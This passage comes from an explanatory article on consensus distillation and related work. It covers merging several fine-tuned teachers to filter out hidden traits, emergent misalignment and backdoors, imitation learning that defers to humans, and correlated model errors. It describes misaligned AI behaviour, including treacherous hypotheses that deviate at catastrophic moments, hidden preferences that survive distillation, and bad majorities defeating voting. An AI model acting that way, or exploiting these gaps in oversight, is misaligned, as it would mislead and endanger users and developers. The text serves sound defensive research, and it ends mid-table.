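| Kimi K2.6, panda prompt alone | 80 of 80 | 41.0 | 0 |
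| Kimi K2.6, eagle prompt alone | 80 of 80 | 33.5 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6, minimum rule | 68 of 68 | 5.1 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.6, base-relative rule | 80 of 80 | 1.5 | 1 |

The private preferences nearly disappeared on both models, and the joke remained. This shows that the token rules can work on models well above 8 billion parameters and with only partial access to their probabilities. The experiment didn't test the full procedure, because no teacher or student was fine-tuned.

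Narang and colleagues also chose the wording of the preference on GPT-3.5 after seeing how the minimum rule performed. With the strongest wording, the two versions shared no candidate word when naming an animal, and the rule abstained on three quarters of the questions. They weakened the wording until the rule abstained on a tenth, though in the final measurement it abstained on 30.5%. They reused the same wording for Kimi, so this selection did not affect the Kimi results. This test is easier than the fine-tuning one because the unprompted models almost never named either animal, whereas in the fine-tuning test the rule had to return to a base rate of nearly 20% for eagles.

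### How much weight the results can bear

In most of these experiments, the "benefit" is a formatting marker. A simple text search counted an answer as a success if its last line began with "Joke:" followed by any text, funny or not. The MASSIVE results are more meaningful, but intent accuracy slightly overstates how well the base-relative rule did. On the harder part of the task, picking out the details of a request, the base-relative rule scored 71% to 72% on a standard measure, compared with about 75% for the minimum rule. The base model scored 41%, so the base-relative rule still kept most of the skill.

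The sources were also much less varied than real vendors would be. In the MASSIVE experiment, teachers with the same kind of medical data trained on the same examples and differed only in random seed. The five bad teachers in the other medical experiment trained on separate examples, but from a single dataset. This similarity makes agreement on the useful skill easier to find than among companies that wrote their own examples. Its effect on the harm is less clear, because similar bad teachers also agree more with one another.

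The 80 medical answers per panel came from 16 questions, so one question that reliably produced bad advice would add five to the count. Narang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions when they calculate their intervals, but the intervals don't account for how results might vary if the models were trained again. They trained one student per panel, and they say this can't establish that students and teachers perform equally well.

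One language model, GPT-5 mini, judged all the medical answers and the misalignment on other subjects. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that rates of emergent misalignment are sensitive to the judge, the score thresholds and the small set of questions that most studies take from the original work. Narang and colleagues took their broad questions from that work too. Domingues and colleagues also tested 8 open-weight models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways. So even when only 2 answers out of 320 are misaligned, behaviour could have changed in ways the questions don't cover. The comparisons between methods are more reliable than the absolute rates, because every method faced the same questions and the same kind of judge.

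All the fine-tuned models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the severity of emergent misalignment correlates with model size (0.67), and that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The medical experiments may therefore have involved a fairly weak form of it. Even pooled training on five parts bad data to one part benign produced only 8 misaligned answers out of 320 outside medicine.

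In most cases examined in the same work, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues were much less optimistic about adjusting the training, so the evidence conflicts. But early stopping takes almost no extra effort, and Narang and colleagues evaluated only the final version of each MASSIVE teacher, so they did not compare it with consensus.

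The merging baseline was also a simple equal average of the adapters. More elaborate methods might not have done better. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) finds that, among merging methods, those designed to prevent interference between models weaken both trained skills and side effects such as emergent misalignment the most, though they weaken the side effects somewhat more than the skills.

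### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have replicated these experiments yet. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) object that the method stops a hidden trait from being expressed but doesn't stop any one dataset from teaching it. This is true of the teachers, which do learn the trait. The student trains on rewritten answers, never on the suppliers' originals, so the objection matters for the student only if the rewritten answers still carry the trait.

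Their own experiment is close to a mirror image of consensus. One model with a hidden animal preference wrote the training data for ten different tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. The tasks differed and the preference was the same throughout, so the part that all ten copies shared was the unwanted one. To find it, Egan and colleagues measure how far each dataset moves the weights in a given direction *v*. If *c*ⱼ(*v*) is that distance for dataset *j*, the inconsistency of the direction is

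ρ(*v*) = Var(*c*ⱼ(*v*)) / mean(*c*ⱼ(*v*))².

A direction in which every dataset moves the weights by nearly the same amount has a low ρ, even if the movement is small. The method estimates the most consistent direction by multiplying the average weight change by the inverse of the matrix *S*, which describes how the changes vary across datasets. Egan and colleagues computed the direction from nine of the adapters and subtracted it from the tenth. On every task where they measured performance, some amount of subtraction removed the animal preference with almost no loss of skill. When they strengthened the direction instead, the model named the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which a developer could use to identify the hidden trait.

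Finding the direction did not require knowing the trait in advance, so these results support the general idea that comparing separately fine-tuned models can expose hidden behaviour. They also suggest that consensus will fail to remove hidden traits when several vendors use the same AI model to write their examples, because their datasets will share that model's traits and a consensus rule will keep them.

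In *The Consensus Trap*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) study what happens when most of the models are wrong in the same way. They ran five copies of a model on questions with checkable answers and added a line to some copies' prompts expressing confidence in a particular wrong answer. When three of the five copies of Llama-3.3-70B had this line in their prompts, majority voting got 0.8% of the questions right on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them.

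Their alternative has the copies take turns writing one shared answer, each adding up to 100 tokens at a time, so that an uncorrupted copy can point out a mistake before the answer is finished. Five such answers then go to a vote. This raised accuracy on the tracking task to 89.1%. Across five models and six benchmarks, the average gain over voting was 25.1 percentage points when most copies were corrupted and 0.1 points when a minority were.

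Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on voting. Suppose three agents answer A and two answer B. If A is right, a rule that withstands two corrupted agents must choose A more than half the time. If B is right, the votes are the same, so the rule still chooses A more than half the time. Therefore, no rule that uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike can handle both cases. This limit doesn't apply to the base-relative rule, which treats the base model differently by using it as the fallback. A bad majority can't win merely by outnumbering the rest, but this protection depends on how good the base model is.

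Taking turns would probably help less against the flaws that motivate consensus distillation. A model can correct an arithmetic slip it recognises, but not a hidden message or disguised security hole it can't detect. Each model also writes up to 100 tokens without any other model's agreement. Liu and colleagues tested only models given corrupted prompts, not models that had learned the flaw in training.

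*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measures how often models agree on a wrong answer. Four models from different families answered test questions, and the system responded only when all four agreed. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.5%, and the system still answered 85% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% of the time because the models made the same mistakes.

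*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) suggests that showing models evidence against their shared answer can catch some cases of wrong consensus in medicine. Groups of models abandoned a wrong consensus 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and a correct one only 3.3% to 5.5% of the time. They still kept most of their wrong answers.

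## What happens when the models agree only in part?

Independent sources won't always agree as closely as the token rules require. One vendor may leave out the joke, two may introduce it in different words, and several may share a flaw.

### When a source leaves out the skill

For cases where one vendor never taught the skill, Narang and colleagues replace unanimity with a quorum *q*, the number of teachers that must support a continuation. A token's raw score is the *q*-th largest probability the teachers give it, and the rule then divides each score by the sum of the scores as usual. With *q* = 3, a token with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.01 scores 0.6, because three teachers give it at least that much. Setting *q* to the number of teachers gives the minimum rule, and setting it to 1 gives the maximum.

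The quorum should be larger than the support of any cost and no larger than the support of the benefit:

max_c |*S*_c| < *q* ≤ |*S*_b|.

To test this, Narang and colleagues used four vendors, each with its own opening, and deleted the joke from all 1,000 of the fourth vendor's answers. Under the minimum rule, none of the 128 test answers ended with a joke. With *q* = 3, 104 ended with a joke, and none began with any vendor's opening. A student trained on the quorum's answers ended 115 of 128 answers with a joke and also used none of the openings.

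The fourth teacher had learned to stop where the other three begin the joke. Suppose those three give "Joke:" a probability of 0.99 and stopping 0.01, while the fourth gives "Joke:" 0.0001 and stopping 0.9999. Taking the minimum across all four teachers gives scores of 0.0001 for "Joke:" and 0.01 for stopping, so after normalization the joke appears about 1% of the time. A quorum of three uses the third-largest probability for each option instead. These are 0.99 and 0.01, so the joke appears 99% of the time.

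Adding teachers does not necessarily cause the same problem. In a pilot with eight teachers, all trained to end with a joke, the minimum rule kept the joke in 117 of 128 answers, compared with 122 for a quorum of three. Narang and colleagues had expected the minimum to collapse, since each extra teacher can only lower it. But they found that the teachers least likely to tell a joke usually spread their probability over many tokens rather than concentrating it on ending the answer. The joke's score was low, but every alternative scored lower, so normalizing the scores made the joke likely again. The minimum rule is therefore more vulnerable to one teacher that has firmly learned to do something else than to several that spread their probability widely.

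### What a quorum lets through

A quorum that can keep a skill some sources lack can also keep a flaw that enough sources share. On the panels that combined voice-assistant requests with medical advice, a quorum of three produced 1, 13 and 36 bad medical answers out of 80 with one, two and three bad teachers, respectively.

A small calculation reproduces much of this pattern. It treats "dangerous" and "safe" as two tokens and uses the earlier figures, where the probability of a dangerous continuation is 60% for a bad teacher and 2% for a benign one. The table compares the resulting probability of a dangerous continuation with the measured number of bad answers.

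| Bad teachers out of four | Quorum of three: calculated | Quorum of three: measured | Minimum: calculated | Minimum: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 of 80 | 4.8% | 8 of 80 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 13 of 80 | 4.8% | 13 of 80 |
| 3 | 60% | 36 of 80 | 4.8% | 13 of 80 |

With one bad teacher, the quorum did better than unanimity. Under unanimity (the minimum rule), that teacher reduced the score of safe continuations from 98% to 40%, but it had no effect on a quorum of three. With three bad teachers, the quorum gave roughly the same result as any one of them alone.

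The middle row shows a weakness in the condition for choosing *q*. Two sources taught the harm and four taught the skill, so *q* = 3 satisfies the inequality, yet 13 of 80 answers were bad, compared with 1 for the base model. The inequality ensures that two harmful sources can't raise the raw score of a dangerous continuation by themselves. But they can lower the scores of all other continuations, which raises the dangerous continuation's share of the probability after normalizing. If both sources gave dangerous continuations a probability of 99.9%, the calculated share would be 95%.

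Narang and colleagues also define a base-relative quorum, which changes the base model's probability only if at least *q* teachers move it in the same direction. In the example with two bad teachers, only those two raise the probability of the dangerous continuations, so it stays at the base model's 2%. With three bad teachers, this version fails too.

Whole-answer consensus has a comparable setting, *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe. With *k* models, an answer needs substantial support from roughly *k* − *s* + 1 of them, so a higher *s* allows answers that fewer models support. This is why, on the panel with one bad teacher, raising *s* from one to three increased the number of medical requests answered from 2 of 80 to 78, with one bad answer.

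Narang and colleagues advise choosing the quorum based on what each source covers and where its data came from, and requiring unanimity when every source should teach the same skill.

### When sources use different words

Two vendors can teach their models the same behavior without using any of the same tokens. Narang and colleagues trained one teacher to introduce its closing joke with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:". The minimum rule kept either label in only 5 of 128 answers. Lowering the quorum to one would recover the joke, but it would also let through behaviors that only one teacher learned, such as writing "Eagle:" or "Topaz:".

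Their remedy, semantic smoothing, adjusts each teacher's probabilities before the consensus rule combines them. At every token, the software does the following:

1. Each teacher writes four trial continuations of up to six tokens.
2. An encoder, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts every continuation. The software measures how similar two continuations are by the cosine of the angle between their lists.
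3. For each continuation, the software looks up the most similar ones from the other teachers and ignores any with a similarity below 0.70.
4. It raises the teacher's probability for the first token of each match.
5. It normalizes each teacher's probabilities, applies the consensus rule, draws one token and discards the trial continuations.

In symbols, teacher *i*'s new probability for token *v* is proportional to

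πᵢ(*v*) + λ Σ_r ρᵢ(*r*) *M*(*r*, *v*).

The sum runs over the teacher's own trial continuations *r*. *M*(*r*, *v*) is the similarity-weighted share of the neighbours of *r* that start with *v* and pass the threshold. ρᵢ(*r*) is the geometric mean of the probabilities the teacher gives to the tokens of *r*. λ controls the strength of the adjustment and was set to 0.5 in the experiment.

Suppose the first teacher gives "Joke:" a probability of nearly 100%, all four of its continuations start that way, and each has a ρ of 0.5. If the second teacher's continuations all start with "Humor:" and count as matches, the first teacher's score for "Humor:" rises by 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1. After normalizing, the first teacher gives each label a probability of about half. The second teacher's score for "Joke:" rises in the same way, so the two now agree on both labels.

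With smoothing, the minimum rule kept a label in 111 of 128 answers, 53 with "Joke:" and 58 with "Humor:". The base-relative rule kept a label in 77. Neither rule let through "Eagle:" or "Topaz:". Three students, trained with different random seeds on answers from the smoothed minimum rule, each kept a label in 110 of 128 answers.

The test case was easier than most real disagreements. Before the comparison, the software reduced any continuation that began with a label and a colon to the label alone, so the encoder mostly had to match "joke" with "humor". Longer answers can give the same advice in a different order, and six tokens may not be enough to show that they agree. With two teachers, smoothing also generates up to 48 trial tokens for every token it keeps, though only while the software rewrites the training answers.

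The encoder now helps determine what counts as support. It treated "Eagle:" and "Topaz:" as different, but it might have treated "Eagle:" and "Falcon:" as similar. Two vendors' differently worded versions of the same dangerous advice could reinforce each other, just as the joke labels did. An encoder might also treat "take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" as similar because they share most of their words. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that richer differences will require more care in choosing the encoder, the similarity measure and the rule for transferring support.

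### When a flaw has the same support as the skill

Suppose the same three of four vendors teach two habits, X and Y, one useful and one harmful. The teachers' probabilities are the same whichever habit is the useful one, because the labels "useful" and "harmful" are not part of any model. A consensus rule that uses only those probabilities therefore produces the same output in either case. If it keeps X and drops Y, it is right only if X is the useful habit.

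This is an identifiability problem: the available data fit two different answers equally well. More computation or a better formula doesn't solve it. A rule could favour whichever habit the teachers show more strongly, but that may be the harmful one. The base model alone doesn't help either, because all three teachers have moved away from it on both habits.

The support margin is an assumption from outside the models that breaks the tie. When it is false, a consensus rule can select the wrong behaviour. Kalai and colleagues prove a result that shows this for a simple rule that samples answers in proportion to their median probability across the models. Let *S* be a majority of the models, Δ their overlap and *U* any set of answers. The rule returns an answer in *U* with probability at most

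(1/Δ) Σᵢ∈S *p*ᵢ(*U*).

If *S* is a safe majority and *U* is the set of unsafe answers, the theorem limits the risk. But Kalai and colleagues point out that it holds equally if *S* is an unsafe majority and *U* is the set of safe answers. For example, if two of three models have an overlap of 0.9 and each gives a safe answer 1% of the time, the combined rule returns a safe answer at most 2.2% of the time.

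A few examples checked by someone who knows the subject, or a trustworthy extra source that teaches X but not Y, can provide the missing information. Adding sources helps only if X and Y then appear in different sets of sources. Four sources form only 15 combinations that could teach a behaviour, so when a dataset changes many behaviours, the same combination will often teach more than one.

### Knowledge that only one source has

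Requiring several models to agree also discards correct knowledge. If only one of four medical datasets includes a recently discovered drug interaction, any quorum above one removes it along with quirks specific to one model. The loss can be large for a company that chose several vendors because they know different things.

Suppose each of four vendors independently teaches a given useful fact with probability 80% and a given error with probability 10%. The table shows how often each has enough support to pass.

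| Quorum | Useful fact passes | Error passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 34.4% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 81.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0.01% |

Unanimity would discard more than half of these facts. A quorum of two or three seems a better compromise, but a specialised fact that each vendor teaches with probability 20% would pass a quorum of two only 18% of the time and a quorum of three 2.7% of the time. More unusual knowledge is harder to distinguish from error by counting how many models agree.

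The loss applies to what fine-tuning adds. If the base model already gave the drug interaction correctly and training on the other three vendors' data didn't change that, all four teachers would still give it correctly. The company may still be able to recover a disputed fact by comparing the separate teachers' answers and having an expert check where they disagree.

### Where the leftover probability goes

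The minimum scores at a given token add up to the overlap *Z*, which leaves 1 − *Z* unassigned. A method can leave that share without an answer, give it to the base model, spread it over the existing scores by normalizing, or hand the decision to a person. In the example from the comparison of the two minimum rules, the base model's probabilities for tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. One teacher raises *b* to 0.92, the other cuts it to 0.05, and the minimum scores are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03.

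| Fallback | *a* | *b* | *c* | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.87, no answer |
| Use the base model | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Normalize | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Ask a person | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.87, the person chooses |

The second row gives the leftover share to the base model as an illustration. This differs from the base-relative rule, which handles each token's change separately.

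Abstaining requires trusting only the teachers, but the user gets no output. Retrying after a failure, as consensus sampling does, gradually moves the result from the first row towards the third.

Returning to the base model always provides an answer, but it works only if the base model is acceptable on that subject. Normalizing doesn't depend on the base model, but it offers the least protection where the teachers disagree most.

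Asking a person is the only one of the four fallbacks that brings in new information, and the answer can reduce later disagreement. Asking about single tokens is impractical, because with an average overlap of 0.9, a 500-token answer would require about 50 questions. Asking makes more sense for larger decisions, which the most detailed theory of this fallback covers.

### Asking the person being imitated

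Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a program (the imitator) that learns to act as a particular person (the demonstrator) would. Unlike earlier theory, theirs covers situations that never restart, such as a sales representative's relationship with a client, where a mistake can't be undone.

The imitator starts with a list of hypotheses about how the demonstrator chooses actions, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the hypotheses that gave that action a higher probability gain weight. The imitator then ranks the hypotheses by weight and consults each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If the weights are 0.90, 0.08, 0.0199 and 0.0001 and α is 0.01, it consults the first three. A smaller α brings in more hypotheses, which makes the imitator more cautious.

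The imitator takes each action with the smallest probability that any consulted hypothesis gives it. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose. If the true hypothesis is among those consulted, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Counting the demonstrator's own choices, the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. This factor can't exceed 2 at any step. Normalizing the minimum probabilities to sum to 1, instead of asking the demonstrator, would allow a factor of 1/(1 − θ), which has no upper limit.

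Averaging the hypotheses would not give this protection. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an ordinary Bayesian imitator has to give meaningful probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out. Further training for reward can then amplify those actions. Taking the minimum probability across the hypotheses removes an action if even one plausible hypothesis rules it out, just as one benign teacher could block bad medical advice that three others supported.

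Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients by deciding on four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator starts with about half a million hypotheses about her choices. A client quits once the recommendations clearly don't follow the expected pattern. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator queried the agent about 487 times on average across 20 runs, and no client quit. On average, three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so the agent made only about 4% of the recommendations herself.

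### What the bounds promise

Let *w* be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and |*A*| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays among those consulted forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. They also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|*A*| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12).

Because this sum is finite, θ must shrink towards zero. The imitator may never stop querying the demonstrator entirely, but it does so less and less often. As long as the true hypothesis stays among those the imitator consults, its choices converge to the demonstrator's. The KL divergence between what happens under the imitator and under the demonstrator grows no faster than *t*^(2/3) over *t* steps, so the average per step falls towards zero. A final theorem shows that if an event is sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely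 with the imitator in charge. The theorem assumes no limit on how bad the event could be.

The theorems' bounds are far from practical. If all the hypotheses in the restaurant example start with equal weight, *w* is about 1 in 531,000. Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴, so the true hypothesis almost certainly stays in. But the bound on the sum of θ³ is then about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the measured number of questions implies a sum of at most about 487. The final theorem gives a useful bound for the full run only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The theorems show that limits exist, and the toy example suggests that the method can work far better than they guarantee. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

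They acknowledge two main weaknesses. Choosing α requires an estimate of *w*, for which they have no general advice. The true hypothesis must also be on the list, an assumption called realizability. They consider this unrealistic in many settings because a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the best approximation on the list rarely caused bad events, but they don't prove it.

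### Objections and replies

Cohen presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training doesn't produce a model with aims of its own. The worry here is a treacherous hypothesis, which predicts the demonstrator perfectly until a wrong prediction would cause a catastrophe.

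Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied with a hard case in which there are *N* decisions and *N* equally weighted hypotheses, only one of them correct. At every decision, all the hypotheses but one agree. The exception is usually a bad hypothesis, but at one decision it is the correct one, and all the bad hypotheses give the same catastrophic answer. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision that is, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/*w*, where *w* is the weight of the correct hypothesis, and this could be astronomically large for a hypothesis as complex as a human being.

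Cohen agreed with the conclusion but thought the case far-fetched. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, he argued that most wrong hypotheses predict badly at first, so each observation rules out a large share of them and the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/*w*. Later, the important quantity is the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the correct one's. He expected this ratio to be manageable because a treacherous hypothesis should be more complicated, since it must compute both the right answer and when to deviate from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it. If specifying the correct hypothesis took 100 more bits than specifying a treacherous one, the ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰.

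Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous hypotheses would deviate. Cohen expected them to choose the same few important moments, so that one question could expose many of them at once. Christiano objected that the imitator is likely to notice and ask when many hypotheses deviate together, so a capable treacherous hypothesis would do better to deviate at some other time.

Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, proposed a rule that needs fewer questions in a simplified case with two actions and no randomness. She assumed that the treacherous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and the correct one has at least δ. The imitator chooses an action if the remaining hypotheses that favour it outweigh those that favour the other by more than ε, or if none favour the other. Otherwise it asks. A margin larger than ε means the treacherous hypotheses can't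 have decided the outcome. Early questions each remove about half the remaining weight, and later ones each remove at least one hypothesis, so the total number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at 1% and δ at 0.01%, that is a little over 100.

Christiano accepted that this settles the number of questions for predictable demonstrators, but not whether ε/δ is small enough. He also pointed out that practical learning methods probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting many could multiply the computation required by the same ratio. A company with four fine-tuned teachers avoids that extra computation, but it has no assurance that any of them is right.

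The discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (abramdemski, 2021) returned to realizability, the assumption that one of the hypotheses is exactly right. If none is, even the benign ones eventually make mistakes and lose weight. If the last benign hypothesis drops out of the consulted group, the remaining treacherous ones could agree on a catastrophic action, and the imitator wouldn't ask for help because they were unanimous. Cohen replied that the most promising place to look for a practical solution is still near the best theoretical one. That is a reason to continue the research, but it doesn't provide a guarantee for cases where no hypothesis is exactly right. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) have since argued more broadly that six well-known arguments for an extinction risk from advanced imitation are flawed, including one that Christiano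 made in 2016.

Asking for help can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that asks in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre may crash while it waits. One reply was that an imitator is only guaranteed to do what the person would do, so if a person taking over at the last moment would crash, the imitator will too. But a person who had been driving all along might have avoided the crash. The theorems that compare these two cases assume that an action has the same effect whoever chose it, and a delay caused by asking breaks that assumption.

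## How independent are separately fine-tuned models?

Every consensus rule relies on the sources having different flaws. Suppose each of four sources has a given flaw with probability 0.1, independently of the others. All four then share it with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, and at least three share it with probability 0.0037. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that a common cause, such as a textbook every vendor used, puts the flaw in all four datasets. This is 200 times the probability that all four have the flaw independently, and more than five times the probability that at least three do.

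Buying from more vendors hardly helps. With eight vendors, the chance that all of them have the flaw by separate accidents drops to one in 100 million, but the chance of a common cause stays at 2%. Halving that 2% would help the company more than doubling the number of vendors.

Partial dependence matters too. If two models each fail with probability *p*, and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability

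*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.1, that is 1% when the failures are uncorrelated, 2.8% at a correlation of 0.2 and 5.5% at 0.5.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 such programs, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment.

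The researchers then ran every program on one million random inputs and compared its 241 output values with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

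Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Even programs written at different universities shared faults.

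Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the faults on casual programming and argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of them. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics' own experiments had never tested whether failures were statistically independent. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, did test this and also rejected independence.

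The reply also notes that two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated, so counting only identical faults underestimates how often programs fail together. Similarly, in fine-tuning, two datasets with different flaws can produce teachers that misbehave on the same prompts.

Knight and Leveson report that voting still helped, with groups of three programs failing at an average rate of 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from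 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. The failures clustered around a few recurring bugs, many of them involving hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Programmers or models can fail together without influencing one another if some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose one question in ten is hard, and each of four models gets 82% of the hard questions and 2% of the others wrong. Each model's error rate is then 10%, but all four are wrong on 4.5% of questions, about 450 times as often as if their errors were independent.

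### Models from different makers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models from different developers are independent. It uses models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Agreement if wrong answers were random | Measured agreement |
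|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Models from the same developer agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace; Helm had no architecture information. These effects are small compared with the gap between random and measured agreement, so most of the agreement remains when the developers differ.

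More accurate models also agree more on their errors. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree about 13.5 points more than two average models do. A company that picks the best model from each of several developers therefore gets less diversity than the number of developers suggests. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

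*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that also takes account of the models' probabilities:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples its answer from its own distribution. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 90% accurate on questions with four options, expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or 81.3%. If their observed agreement is 86%, κ is about 0.25.

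Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains much of the trend.

Both measures assume that a model that errs is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. If one wrong option looks right to almost anyone, models will agree on it however they were trained. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that judgements about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the assumed baseline and the set of models compared. This uncertainty is more about why models agree than about the risk. Knight and Leveson observed that, for a system in use, it only matters that the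 programs fail together, whatever the reason.

### Different data, similar misalignment

Multiple-choice tests measure all of a model's errors, most of which probably come from pretraining. Consensus depends more narrowly on whether the unwanted *changes* made by fine-tuning differ between sources. Emergent misalignment is a difficult case because several kinds of bad data produce it.

Researchers can compare these changes by looking at the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token inside a model. Subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones gives a direction associated with misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues extracted such directions from models misaligned by different datasets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the cosine similarities between them were mostly above 0.8, where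 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a case in which removing such a direction cut one model's rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%.

The models in that evidence were all fine-tuned from one released model. According to the same review, their updates converged from a common starting point, which doesn't show that different base models would converge too. The review attributes the convergence to fine-tuning using directions the model already had. If so, the base model is a common cause, because separate vendors' data acts on the same existing weakness.

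Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this. They used a model's activations on a prompt before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer to that prompt would be afterward. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a more limited overlap among three separately trained adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The misaligned models shared three attention-head locations (attention heads move information between tokens), but activations from one model could only partly replace those of another at these locations.

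There is also evidence against a universal direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compared a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on insecure code from the same base. Removing the medical model's own direction made that model less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code model's direction made it more misaligned. By the paper's measures, three advice datasets from earlier work resemble one another, and insecure code is far from all three.

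This is awkward for consensus, because vendors filling the same order tend to produce similar datasets, and the evidence for convergence is strongest for similar datasets. Suppose three vendors' data raise the probability of some harmful reply from 1% in the base model to 5%, 10% and 30%. The base-relative rule keeps 5%, because all three teachers moved in the same direction. A fourth teacher that stayed at 1% would block the increase, so the support margin could still hold if at least one vendor's data were clean enough. It fails if every dataset is bad in its own way but triggers the same side effect.

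### Flaws that the base model already had

Teachers can inherit a flaw from the base model even if none of their fine-tuning data are bad. If the base model already gives a wrong answer and no teacher's data correct it, every teacher will give that answer too. Averaging the weights keeps the base weights in full, the minimum rule and whole-answer consensus keep the answer because all the teachers agree on it, and the base-relative rule has no change to remove. A backdoor planted during pretraining would pass through in the same way, unless fine-tuning happened to erase it.

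The rules differ when some of the data correct the flaw. Suppose the base model gives a wrong continuation a probability of 30%. Fine-tuning lowers this to 2% in three teachers, but the fourth stays at 30% because its vendor's data don't cover the subject. The calculation below treats "wrong" and "right" as the only two tokens.

| Method | Probability of the wrong continuation |
|---|---|
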